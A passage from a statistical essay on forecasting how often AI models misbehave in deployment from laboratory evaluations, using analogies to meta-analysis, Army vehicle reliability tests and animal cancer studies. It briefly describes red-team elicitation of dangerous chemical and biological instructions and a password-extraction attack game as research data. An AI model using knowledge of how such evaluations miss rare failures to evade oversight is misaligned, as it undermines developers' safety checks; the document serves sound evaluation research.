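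The rule of three applies to behavior that graders already look for. A new kind of misbehavior has no grading prompt, and a reviewer could easily dismiss a single example. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten such types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. This requires about 20 expected events per type, or 2.9 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 conversations. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000. The threshold would be even higher if the audit could miss a type with ten examples.

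### The average and the spread

If each of J pairs has a sampling variance of s² = 1/x + 1/y, the estimate of the average log factor μ has variance

(τ² + s²) / J

This is a special case of the usual random-effects formula. *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference* gives the general version and warns that it can be unsatisfactory in practice, when analysts have to use estimates of both variances.

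More traffic reduces s² but not τ². Suppose τ is 0.8 and a developer has five pairs with 16 events on each side. The variance of μ is (0.64 + 0.125) / 5 = 0.153, so the average factor is known to within a multiple of 2.2. Unlimited data on the same five pairs would reduce that multiple only to 2.0, while adding five more pairs, also with 16 events on each side, would reduce it to 1.7.

A genetics simulation shows the same pattern. *Meta-regression of genome-wide association studies to estimate age-varying genetic effects* varied cohort size from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Larger cohorts reduced the standard errors of fixed-effect methods, which assume no spread between cohorts, but hardly changed those of random-effects methods. The number of studies matters more than their size. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson and Turner, 2017) examined 1,991 medical meta-analyses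 and found that at least five studies were needed for pooling to give more statistical power reasonably consistently than the individual studies did.

The spread τ is harder to estimate than the average. If sampling error is negligible, the squared estimate times (J − 1) / τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives these intervals:

| Pairs | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of its estimate | Interval if the estimate is 0.5 |
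|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.26 to 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.30 to 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.38 to 0.73 |

With three pairs, the data are compatible with forecasts accurate to within a factor of 1.7 and with forecasts that could be off by a factor of almost 500, so the prior for τ determines how accurate the forecasts are estimated to be. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes a similar problem in medicine, where analysts use the spreads found in earlier meta-analyses to predict the spread in a new one. The prediction was fairly tight with 40 earlier analyses, but with only the latest five, a large spread could no longer be ruled out.

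These intervals apply to independent draws, but the 36 GPT-5 pairs contain only nine draws of the behavior part of the log factor and four of the release part. Even with perfect measurements, the interval for the spread between behaviors would run from 0.68 to 1.9 times its estimate, and the interval for the spread between releases would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times its estimate. More releases would narrow only the second interval.

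### Dividing a grading budget

Williams and colleagues used a separate grading prompt for each behavior, so the cost of grading is roughly proportional to the number of turns times the number of behaviors. A developer with a fixed budget who grades more behaviors therefore has to grade fewer turns.

Suppose the budget covers 3.2 million gradings, every behavior occurs about 10 times per 100,000 turns, and the laboratory tests are large enough to ignore their error. The developer can expect 320 field events in total, however the budget is divided. With J pairs, each has 320/J events, so s² = J/320, and the variance of μ simplifies to

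τ² / J + 1/320

The sampling part depends only on the total number of events. Spreading them over more pairs costs nothing there and reduces the other part. For τ = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Pairs | Turns per pair | Expected field events per pair | Average factor known to within | Standard error of τ, as a share of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800,000 | 80 | 1.65 | 43% |
| 8 | 400,000 | 40 | 1.44 | 29% |
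| 20 | 160,000 | 16 | 1.28 | 20% |
| 40 | 80,000 | 8 | 1.21 | 17% |
| 80 | 40,000 | 4 | 1.17 | 16% |

The standard error of τ is smallest when each pair has 1/τ² events, which is four here. Four is too few in practice because the normal approximation is poor at such low counts. Adding pairs beyond 20 also brings little gain, and every new behavior needs its own laboratory test.

A simulation study gives another reason to avoid very small counts. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested the standard methods for predicting the true effect in a new study across 3,024 scenarios. In one scenario, the sampling variance was twice the between-study variance, which for τ = 0.5 means four events on each side. The estimate of τ was often zero, and even with 30 studies, a noticeable group of the 95% intervals covered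 only about 40% of the true effects. When the between-study variance was 2.5 times the sampling variance, which for τ = 0.5 means 20 events on each side, the most common methods averaged close to 95% coverage with 15 studies.

A sensible target is therefore 15 to 20 behaviors, each with 16 to 20 events in the evaluation suite and 16 to 20 in deployment. OpenAI is close to this in deployment, where Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. But only nine of those categories have Challenging Prompts, so the shortage is in evaluations.

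### A behavior with no field data

Even if the laboratory rate and average factor are known perfectly, the 95% range for a new behavior extends by a factor of e^(1.96τ) above and below the forecast. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the range is 6.8 to 15 if τ = 0.2, 3.8 to 27 if τ = 0.5, and 2.1 to 48 if τ = 0.8.

Field data on the behavior itself have no such limit. With y events, the log of the field rate has a variance of about 1/y, which equals τ² when y = 1/τ². The laboratory evidence is therefore worth at most 1/τ² field events, which is 25 events for τ = 0.2, four for τ = 0.5 and 1.6 for τ = 0.8.

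Medical statisticians use the same calculation to decide how many patients a prior counts as. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) starts with the standard case, where one observation has variance s² and a normal prior with variance s²/n₀ counts as n₀ observations. On the log scale, one event has a variance of about 1, so a prior with variance τ² counts as about 1/τ² events. Röver and colleagues gave an example using patients on placebo in trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The prediction from earlier trials had a standard error of 0.70, compared with 3.2 for a single patient, so the earlier data counted as 3.2² / 0.70², or about 21 patients.

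The limit disappears only if τ is zero. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) makes this point about animal experiments, where control animals from old studies can supplement those in a new one. If all studies share one true rate, each old animal's contribution is easy to calculate. The more the studies differ, the less the old data contribute.

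The figure of 1/τ² is an upper limit because the laboratory rate and the average factor also have errors. Suppose τ is 0.5, the laboratory test has 50 events, and the average factor comes from five pairs with 16 events on each side. The variance of the forecast is 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.075 = 0.345, so the forecast is worth 2.9 events rather than the upper limit of four.

With a single earlier pair, the developer is worse off. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, show that the variance is s² + 2τ², because both the old pair and the new one deviate from the unknown average. For τ = 0.5 and 16 events on each side, that comes to 0.625, or 1.6 events. A single pair also gives no information about τ, so τ depends entirely on the prior. Their example used observational data on 70 patients to inform a trial in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney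 disease. The 70 patients were worth about 26 under a half-normal prior for τ with a scale of 0.5, 46 with a scale of 0.25, and 13 with a scale of 1.

If the log factors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, different definitions of how many observations a prior is worth give different values. For one heavy-tailed prior whose normal counterpart would be worth 100 observations, Neuenschwander and colleagues found values from 33 to 133, with their own method giving 67.

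Field events quickly dominate the estimate once they arrive. The pooling weight on the field count is y / (y + 1/τ²), so for τ = 0.5 it is 50% after four events and 80% after 16. The table shows the 95% uncertainty in the field rate at each stage, as a factor either way, assuming the laboratory rate and average factor are known exactly.

| Laboratory evidence | No field events needed | 4 field events | 16 field events | 64 field events |
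|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| τ = 0.5 | 2.66 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| τ = 0.8 | 4.80 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| None | No estimate | 2.66 | 1.63 | 1.28 |

The first column is the forecast before release. After 16 events, the laboratory evidence still helps noticeably if τ is 0.2 but hardly matters if τ is 0.5 or more.

Four events correspond to 40,000 turns if the behavior occurs at a rate of 10 per 100,000, and to four million turns if the rate is 1 per million. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 averaged about 50,000 conversations a day. At that pace, the field data would outweigh the laboratory evidence within a day for the more common behavior and after about 80 days for the rarer one. Laboratory evidence is therefore most valuable for rare behaviors, but exchangeability is also hardest to defend for them.

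The preceding analysis assumes that τ is known. If the developer has instead estimated it as 0.5 from 20 pairs with negligible sampling error, the range for a new behavior is a factor of 2.9 rather than 2.7. If the same estimate comes from five pairs, the factor is 4.6, and if it comes from three, the factor is 12.

Such intervals reach their stated coverage only on average over many repetitions. Mátrai and colleagues found that the parametric bootstrap reached 95% average coverage even with three to five studies. But with five studies and a large spread, about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A developer has only one set of pairs, so it cannot tell which kind of interval it has produced.

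### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test with no failures can still show which prompts came closest to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behavior. A prompt that produced a refusal in the test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions.

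The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the log of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score at the top end. The method fits this line to the ten scores and extends it to the size of the deployment.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% multiplied −log p by 0.75. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts does the same. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 49. (The real method fits all ten points, not just two.)

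Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts, written by a language model, that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for the straight line. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

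Aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of N replies shows the behavior, is closer to a field rate than the highest probability is. For a field rate of q, it is about 1 − e^(−Nq). Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. If an error of that size were typical for q, the 1/τ² rule would make the forecast worth about a tenth of a field event. That corresponds to very little traffic for a common behavior, but to about 100 million replies for one that occurs once in a billion replies.

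Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt and looked for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but the sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk more efficiently and uses the results in the same kind of forecast, to find the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds a chosen risk. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds it, a deployment of 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one.

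These methods improve the hierarchical model's estimate of the laboratory rate, especially when the count is zero, but they do not estimate the transfer factor. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and leave shifts between them to later work. The method is therefore best suited to prompts drawn from real traffic, as in deployment simulation, where it could extend the forecast below one event in 200,000 messages. With Challenging Prompts, the developer would still need a transfer factor.

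Even without a shift, the forecast can be too high or too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error into several parts, one of which comes from how the method places the test scores on the line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic average such a score is about a 1-in-1,780 event. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only 5%. The fitted scores therefore rise too steeply with rarity, and the forecast is usually too high. With ten points and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the effect is like forecasting for a deployment 2.2 times as large as the real one. The version presented at ICML 2026, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls overestimation the safety-favorable direction. This bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk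 only a third of the time. A different rule for placing the points would remove it.

The remaining parts depend on the model under test. The forecast is too high if the highest scores grow more slowly than the line, and too low if they grow faster. The most dangerous case is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. About 82% of the time, a test of 96 layouts contains none of these and a deployment of 1,920 contains at least one, so the line describes only the ordinary layouts.

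Forecasts from real prompts had similar errors. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts made from 44 prompts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the predicted one, with no clear trend by model size. On a broader set of flagged or toxic prompts, with deployments ten times the size of the test, forecasts were on average too low when made from 1,000 prompts and too high when made from 25,000, so a developer can't assume that the error will be on the safe side.

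Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that forecasts can be wrong even when test and deployment prompts are similar overall. Two distributions of risk can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount at the extreme end, if the deployment is large enough. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, they drew the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They could reduce the error by fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast, but this required samples of the deployment prompts.

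## Military vehicles: from developmental to operational tests

The US armed forces have compared two failure rates of this kind for decades. In a *developmental test*, engineers check that a new system meets its specifications. They control the conditions, the testing can last for years, and the design may change during that time. In an *operational test*, soldiers use production models in conditions as close to combat as safety allows. The operational test of the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle that the Army tested in 2003, lasted two weeks. The developmental failure rate corresponds to the laboratory rate, and the operational failure rate to the field rate.

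Most systems fail more often in the operational test than in the developmental test, so the transfer factor is usually above 1. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) shows the gap for 44 Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004. It suggests that the gap arises because developmental tests use highly trained operators, leave out enemy forces, follow a script, and simulate some of the system's functions.

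The Army analyst Paul Ellner described to the council a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still on base power while contractor technicians operated it, and the turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove it on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4%. However the total failure rate changed, these shares imply that the turret's transfer factor was (0.604 / 0.396) / (0.08 / 0.92) = 17.5 times that of the rest of the vehicle. When analysts reweighted the developmental results to match the planned mix of missions, the turret's share rose to 23.9%. The mission mix therefore explains a factor of 3.6 and leaves a factor of 4.9 unexplained. Correcting for the operational profile, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do for language models, would have closed less than half of this gap on the logarithmic scale.

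### A factor learned from earlier systems

If similar systems all had the same ratio of operational to developmental failure rates, the military could estimate this factor from past programs and apply it to each new design. The idea came from Donald Gaver and Patricia Jacobs of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Anderson (1994) tested it in *Current Issues Concerning Reliability Estimation in Operational Test and Evaluation*. Researchers at the school had heard that operational failure rates were roughly four times developmental ones. Anderson simulated ten systems with a true factor of 4 and an average of four failures in each test. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated factor averaged 4.04, with a standard deviation of 0.94. For one new system, predictions from developmental failures alone had a mean squared error only 24% larger than estimates from an operational test.

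This result depends on τ being 0. The variance of the log prediction is then 0.30 (1/4 from the new system's own failures plus 1/40 + 1/40 from the earlier systems), compared with 0.25 for an operational test. If τ were 0.5, the variance would nearly double. Anderson called a constant factor idealistic and set up a hierarchical version in which each system's factor came from a gamma distribution, but he couldn't solve the equations. *Changeover inference* (Dippery, 1997) returned to estimating the factor from historical data by maximum likelihood and used resampling to measure the estimate's uncertainty.

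In 2001, Samaniego, Steffey and Tran gave the factor a prior distribution. The National Academies' *Current Research in Reliability Modeling and Inference*, a workshop report, illustrates their approach with invented data. The average time to failure is 19.53 hours in developmental tests and 16.09 in operational tests. If operational lifetimes are assumed to be 0.75 times developmental ones, the combined estimate is 14.73 hours. This is lower than either average because 0.75 times 19.53 hours is 14.65. When the factor is known, adding developmental data always reduces the expected squared error. When it is uncertain and the prior is badly wrong, using operational data alone can give a smaller error.

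A National Research Council panel that advised the Army on the Stryker proposed in the National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice* (2004) that the ratio of operational to developmental failure rates may be roughly constant for a particular group of failure modes. The ratio might be 2, for example, if rough terrain and rough driving exceed the vehicle's limits twice as often in operational testing. Analysts could learn this ratio from earlier systems and use it for the same type of component in a new one. The panel said the ratio deserves more confidence when it appears constant over broader experience. When the rates differ too much to assume a constant ratio, the panel suggested treating them as random effects, which amounts to estimating their spread.

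The panel also complained that the necessary archives rarely exist, because few managers will pay to store data that may only help a later program. As a result, estimates of the typical gap differ widely. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, put operational results at two to four times worse than developmental ones in its report for fiscal year 2004, and sometimes more than ten times worse. Other defense analysts put the typical loss of reliability at 20% to 50% (a factor of 1.25 to 2) or 10% to 30% (a factor of 1.1 to 1.4). If DOT&E's range of two to four covered the middle half of systems, τ would be about 0.5, and developmental evidence would be worth at most four operational failures.

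Some experts objected to combining the data at all. At the workshop, Ernest Seglie argued that the two environments produce very different failure modes, and that pooling is dangerous until someone understands why the factor differs from 1. He preferred to use the factor to find out which failures developmental tests miss. Samaniego replied that wide priors and sensitivity analysis offer protection, and that pooling doesn't stop anyone from investigating causes. Another participant, Larry Crow, asked how much of the increase came from new failure modes and how much from higher rates of known ones. This matters because a multiplicative factor can only describe known modes. If a failure can't happen in the developmental test, its rate there is zero, and multiplying that rate by any factor still predicts zero failures in operation.

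### The Stryker study

Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, applied a hierarchical model to eight variants of the Stryker that share a chassis. They counted 131 system aborts (failures that take a vehicle out of service or keep it from entering service) in 192,793 miles of developmental testing and 68 in 66,749 miles of operational testing. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between aborts.

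The military's standard analysis divides operational miles by operational aborts, separately for each variant. This works poorly when there are few aborts. The commander's vehicle had one abort in 8,494 miles, so the estimate was 8,494 miles per abort, with a 95% interval from 1,525 to 335,495, although none of these vehicles had driven more than about 2,000 miles in the test. The medical evacuation vehicle, which had no developmental data, had no aborts in 1,967 operational miles, so the standard analysis could give only a lower limit of 657 miles per abort.

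The hierarchical model describes the miles that a vehicle of variant j drives before an abort:

```
developmental miles ~ Weibull(scale ηⱼ, shape β)
operational miles   ~ Weibull(scale shift × ηⱼ, shape β)
ηⱼ ~ Gamma(a, b),  j = 1, ..., 8
```

Under a Weibull distribution, the probability of driving t miles without an abort is exp(−(t/η)^β). If β is 1, this is the exponential distribution, and the risk per mile is constant. If β is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then falls. The model also allows for runs that ended without an abort. Mechanics discovered nine aborts while repairing another one, and these were recorded at zero miles. The model fills in plausible distances for them.

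The scales ηⱼ vary around an average, but every variant has the same shift. The model therefore partially pools the failure rates and completely pools the transfer factor.

Dickinson and colleagues estimated the shift at 0.83, with a 95% credible interval of 0.53 to 1.26, and put the probability that reliability was worse in operation at 83%. A maximum-likelihood version of the model gave 0.77. For the commander's vehicle, the estimate fell to 2,664 miles between aborts, with an interval of 1,291 to 5,346.

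The medical vehicle's estimate was 2,529 miles, with an interval of 751 to 7,245 that includes values well below the requirement. Most of the information came from the other seven variants. The interval's width may also depend on the priors for a and b, which resemble the default that Gelman criticized. An AI developer making a forecast before release has a laboratory rate, but the medical vehicle had none, so the model had to borrow the failure rate itself from the other variants.

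### Reconciling 0.83 with 1.5

The raw totals give a transfer factor of (68 / 66,749) / (131 / 192,793) = 1.50. The shift of 0.83 applies to miles between failures, so the comparable factor for failures per mile is its inverse, 1.20, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.89.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the length of the runs. The 2004 panel warned that many short runs are not equivalent to a few long ones unless lifetimes are exponential. Dickinson and colleagues estimated β at 0.74, which means the risk was highest at the start of a run. Operational runs averaged 556 miles and developmental runs 1,348, so vehicles in the operational test drove a larger share of their miles in the risky early stretch.

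The average risk per mile over a run of length t is proportional to t^(β − 1). Shorter runs therefore raise it by a factor of (1,348 / 556)^0.26 = 1.26. At the same mileage, the shift raises it by a factor of (1 / 0.83)^0.74 = 1.15. The product is 1.45, close to the raw 1.50, even though this calculation treats all runs in a phase as equally long. An AI developer could get a similarly misleading ratio by comparing short test conversations with long real ones, if the risk of misbehavior changes during a conversation.

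### Whether one shift fits every variant

Dickinson and colleagues found no significant evidence that β varied between variants, but they did not let the shift vary. Their counts allow a rough check of whether the shift varied, under the simpler exponential model. The best estimate of a single factor for all variants is 1.58 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.14). The last column of the table shows how many of each variant's aborts would be expected in operation with that factor.

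| Variant | Developmental aborts / miles | Operational aborts / miles | Transfer factor | Operational aborts expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer squad | 35 / 25,095 | 13 / 3,771 | 2.47 | 9.2 |
| Antitank missile | 17 / 30,086 | 12 / 10,334 | 2.06 | 10.2 |
| Infantry carrier | 39 / 61,623 | 35 / 29,982 | 1.84 | 32.2 |
| Fire support | 11 / 24,385 | 1 / 2,306 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Reconnaissance | 11 / 23,742 | 2 / 5,374 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
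| Mortar carrier | 7 / 3,702 | 4 / 4,521 | 0.47 | 7.2 |
| Commander's | 11 / 24,160 | 1 / 8,494 | 0.26 | 4.3 |

The largest factor is almost ten times the smallest, but the four below 1 all come from variants with at most four operational aborts. A chi-squared test of whether the seven factors are equal gives 12.1 on 6 degrees of freedom. If they were equal, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

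This result is hard to interpret. As the 2004 panel pointed out, such tests rarely detect real differences in small datasets. But the exponential model also understates chance variation, because with β at 0.74, the variance of the counts in long runs is up to 1.9 times what that model allows. Dividing 12.1 by 1.9 gives 6.4, about what chance alone would produce. A standard moment estimate of τ from the seven log factors is 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with one shared shift, but also with a spread so large that the shared shift would poorly predict the result for any single variant.

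The choice matters most for the engineer squad vehicle, which had the worst operational record. Its operational data alone give 290 miles between aborts, with an interval of 170 to 545. The hierarchical model gives 608, with an interval of 344 to 1,043 that just includes the 1,000-mile requirement. Part of this increase comes from switching to a Weibull distribution. With an exponential distribution throughout, a common factor gives about 410 miles, and factors that vary with a τ of 0.4 give about 340. The common factor gives a higher estimate because it attributes much of the vehicle's poor operational record to chance.

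### Models that fix the direction of change

Dickinson and colleagues used a gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior for the shift, which allowed vehicles to do better in operation than in development. A 2015 article by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, used a Beta(1, 1) prior, which is uniform between 0 and 1, so reliability can only get worse in operation. This restriction probably matters little for the Stryker, since the factor estimated with the exponential model is already above 1.

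It matters more in the article's other example, an imaginary family of four vehicles tested in three phases with repairs in between. In that model, repairs can only lower the failure rate. The estimated distance between failures rises from about 50 miles to 60 and then 90 for all four vehicles, but separate analyses of each phase show reliability growth for only two of them. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes growth and recommend sensitivity analyses. A one-sided prior would be hard to justify for AI, where the factor can be above or below 1.

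Phased models can also use more of the data. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Common Components Across Multiple System Configurations* (Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues, 2015) analyzed eight prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the planned replacement for the Humvee. It estimated a rate for each of 26 failure modes and a separate effect for the repairs to each mode after the first two phases. The tests produced 91 failures that ended a mission, but 1,321 failures in total when less serious failures of essential parts were included. AI developers could likewise get more events by counting milder violations, provided that mild and severe violations have similar transfer factors.

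They then planned an operational test for one component, a fire extinguishing system, assuming its reliability would fall by 10% to 30%. If the test allowed one failure, their method needed 2,940 miles, compared with 7,780 for the classical method. However, their formula appears to multiply the failure rate by a number between 0.1 and 0.3, which would make the component several times more reliable in operation. If they calculated the mileage this way, the saving is overstated. *Assessing reliability using developmental and operational test data* (Wayne and Modarres, 2014) treats the loss of reliability as an unknown scale parameter and estimates it along with the other unknowns.

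Changes in how people use a system can be as hard to handle as repairs. *Estimating System Reliability from Heterogeneous Data* (Browning, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) describes a self-propelled howitzer whose planned 18-hour mission changed during testing from 17.4 miles and 223 rounds fired to about 58 miles and 104 rounds. The first developmental test produced 45 failures in 134 miles and 1,000 rounds. A later, more realistic test with soldiers produced 25 failures in 864 miles and 1,247 rounds. The transfer factor between the two tests is 0.09 if failures are counted per mile but 0.45 if they are counted per round. Engineers had also modified the howitzer between the tests, so neither number measures the effect of realism alone.

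### Accelerated life tests

Manufacturers often cannot wait for a product to fail under normal conditions, so they run accelerated life tests, exposing it to higher temperatures or stresses than customers would and extrapolating to ordinary use. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, note that engineers usually justify the extrapolation, correctly or not, with a model that has some basis in physics. For temperature, this is often the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with heat. With a typical activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a component ages about 26 times as fast at 85 °C as at 40 °C. Engineers can test at several temperatures and check whether the failure times follow the equation.

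When the relation between test results and failures in use is unknown, manufacturers can sometimes estimate it from products already sold. *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability* (Meeker, Escobar and Hong, 2009) fits a model to life tests and field data, such as warranty returns, and uses it to predict failure times for a newly designed product with two failure modes. The predictions apply to products used in the same environment as the earlier ones. *Joint modelling accelerated life tests and field data for reliability prediction* (Xu, Liu and colleagues) addresses environments that change over time, and field data in which most products have not failed yet.

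OpenAI's Challenging Prompts resemble an accelerated test, since a few hundred trials produce misbehavior that might take hundreds of thousands of ordinary turns to appear. The method of Meeker and colleagues corresponds to estimating a transfer factor from earlier models. But no known equation relates the difficulty of a prompt to the rate of misbehavior, so a developer can't calculate the factor from the test conditions. The 2004 panel's cautions about accelerated tests also apply. Extra stress can cause failures that would never happen in service, and those failures can hide ones that would.

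### How far the vehicle results apply to AI

AI evaluation, like vehicle testing, begins with controlled tests, followed by use under realistic conditions. Stryker variants share a chassis, much as the different behaviors in a release share one model. Analysts in both fields often have only a few events for the case they care about most, and the system may change between the two measurements.

Vehicle failures are easier to detect than AI misbehavior, because a crew notices when its vehicle breaks down, while an AI developer relies on graders who may miss it when a model misbehaves. Engineers can also take apart a failed bearing and tell whether a sudden shock or ordinary wear damaged it, which helps them judge whether the same factor should apply to the next design. An AI developer usually knows less about why a model misbehaved.

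The military also runs a realistic test between development and full production, and US law requires the tester to be independent of the developer. Even this test only approximates service in war. The closest equivalent in AI is deployment simulation, which OpenAI runs itself. For hate in GPT-5.4, the simulation's factor was 1.6, similar to the Stryker's, while the factor from the Challenging Prompts was far smaller. One behavior is weak evidence, but a common factor seems more plausible for tests that imitate real use than for tests that select the hardest cases.

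## Animal tests, human cancer and borrowed trial data

The Army can test a new vehicle by giving it to soldiers and counting the breakdowns, but toxicologists may not expose people to a suspected carcinogen just to see how many develop cancer. Human data come mostly from accidents, workplaces and medical treatment, and there are none for most substances. Estimates of human risk therefore rely on experiments with animals and cell cultures.

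DuMouchel and Jeffrey Harris developed a hierarchical model for this problem in a 1981 working paper, *Bayes and empirical Bayes methods for combining cancer experiments in man*. A statistics journal published the model in 1983 with comments from other statisticians, whose main objections apply equally to a model of AI misbehavior.

### Filling the human column

DuMouchel and Harris arranged their data in a table with a row for each substance, such as roofing tar, cigarette smoke or diesel emissions, and a column for each test system. The column for lung cancer in people had only a few entries. The other columns held results such as tumor initiation in mice and mutations in mammalian cells.

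An entry is the logarithm of the substance's potency, which is the slope of a straight line relating dose to response. For substance i in test system j, the model is:

```
observed log potency = θᵢⱼ + sampling error
θᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + cⱼ + gᵢⱼ
gᵢⱼ ~ Normal(mean 0, standard deviation σ)
```

Here m is the overall average. The substance effect aᵢ is high for substances that are potent in every system, and the system effect cⱼ is high for systems that react strongly to every substance. The interaction gᵢⱼ is the remainder, which can arise, for example, because mice break down one substance faster than people do.

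All the interactions come from one normal distribution, so they are exchangeable. Their spread, σ, measures how relevant the systems are to one another. DuMouchel and Harris described it as an error of uncertain relevance, separate from the sampling error within each experiment. Like τ, σ can range from 0 to very large values. If σ is 0, a substance twice as potent as another in mice is also twice as potent in people. If σ is large enough, mouse results are useless for predicting human risk.

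In one example from radiation research, the interactions are small. Bijwaard and Dekkers (2007), in *Bone Cancer Risk of 239Pu in Humans Derived from Animal Models*, found that plutonium-239 was about eight times as toxic as radium-226 in mice, rats and beagles alike. They used this ratio to estimate the risk of plutonium in people, which amounts to adding log 8, or 2.1, to the table's human entry for radium.

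DuMouchel and Harris's model estimates any empty entry in a similar way, but it also allows for the interactions. Suppose human log potencies are on average 2.0 below those in a mouse test and 1.0 below those in a cell test. A substance with no human data scores 3.5 in mice and 1.9 in cells. Subtracting the average differences gives human estimates of 1.5 from the mouse test and 0.9 from the cell test, which average 1.2.

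To see how accurate this is, suppose that the system effects are known, sampling error is negligible, and the prior for the substance effect is flat. With k tests, the variance of the human estimate is then

σ² (1 + 1/k)

The interactions in the tests average out as k grows, but the interaction in people does not. If σ is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.85 with one test and 0.73 with two, and never falls below 0.60. A developer could therefore improve a forecast by testing the same behavior in a second, quite different way, but would gain little from a tenth test. With one test, this is the transfer-factor model, where the average log factor μ is the difference between the two system effects and the between-pair spread τ is σ√2.

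When a substance has some human data, the model combines those data with the rest of the table. The estimate from the human study of roofing tar had a standard deviation of 1.41 on the log scale, and pooling reduced it to 1.02. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so the other entries supplied 1 − 1.02²/1.41², or 48%, of the final precision.

### Kass's objections

In *Bayes Methods for Combining the Results of Cancer Studies in Humans*, a comment printed with the article, the statistician Robert Kass (1983) judged that 1.02 was too small. He considered the exchangeable normal distribution the most important cause for concern. Although it looks neutral, using it amounts to a firm belief that the situation is very simple, with every interaction varying around zero by a similar amount.

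Kass thought it more plausible that the model holds within certain groups of species and substances, but nobody knows which ones belong together. He would have hesitated to use the model without more theory or data on this. An AI developer has the same difficulty. Transfer factors might be similar among kinds of disallowed content and quite different for tool misuse, but a handful of pairs isn't enough to show which behaviors to group together.

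Kass also objected that pooling overstates precision, because the reduction in variance is unjustified if the model is wrong. He added that even the original 1.41 might be too small, because the roofing tar data came from an observational study.

The problem got worse when DuMouchel and Harris used the same data to select a model and then estimate the potencies. Selection made the remaining interactions more alike, and the standard deviation for roofing tar fell to 0.74. By the same calculation as before, 72% of the precision now came from other entries. If the logarithms are natural, the 95% interval was a factor of 16 either way with the human data alone, 7.4 after pooling, and 4.3 after selection. Kass rejected the last figure as a summary of what anyone knew about roofing tar.

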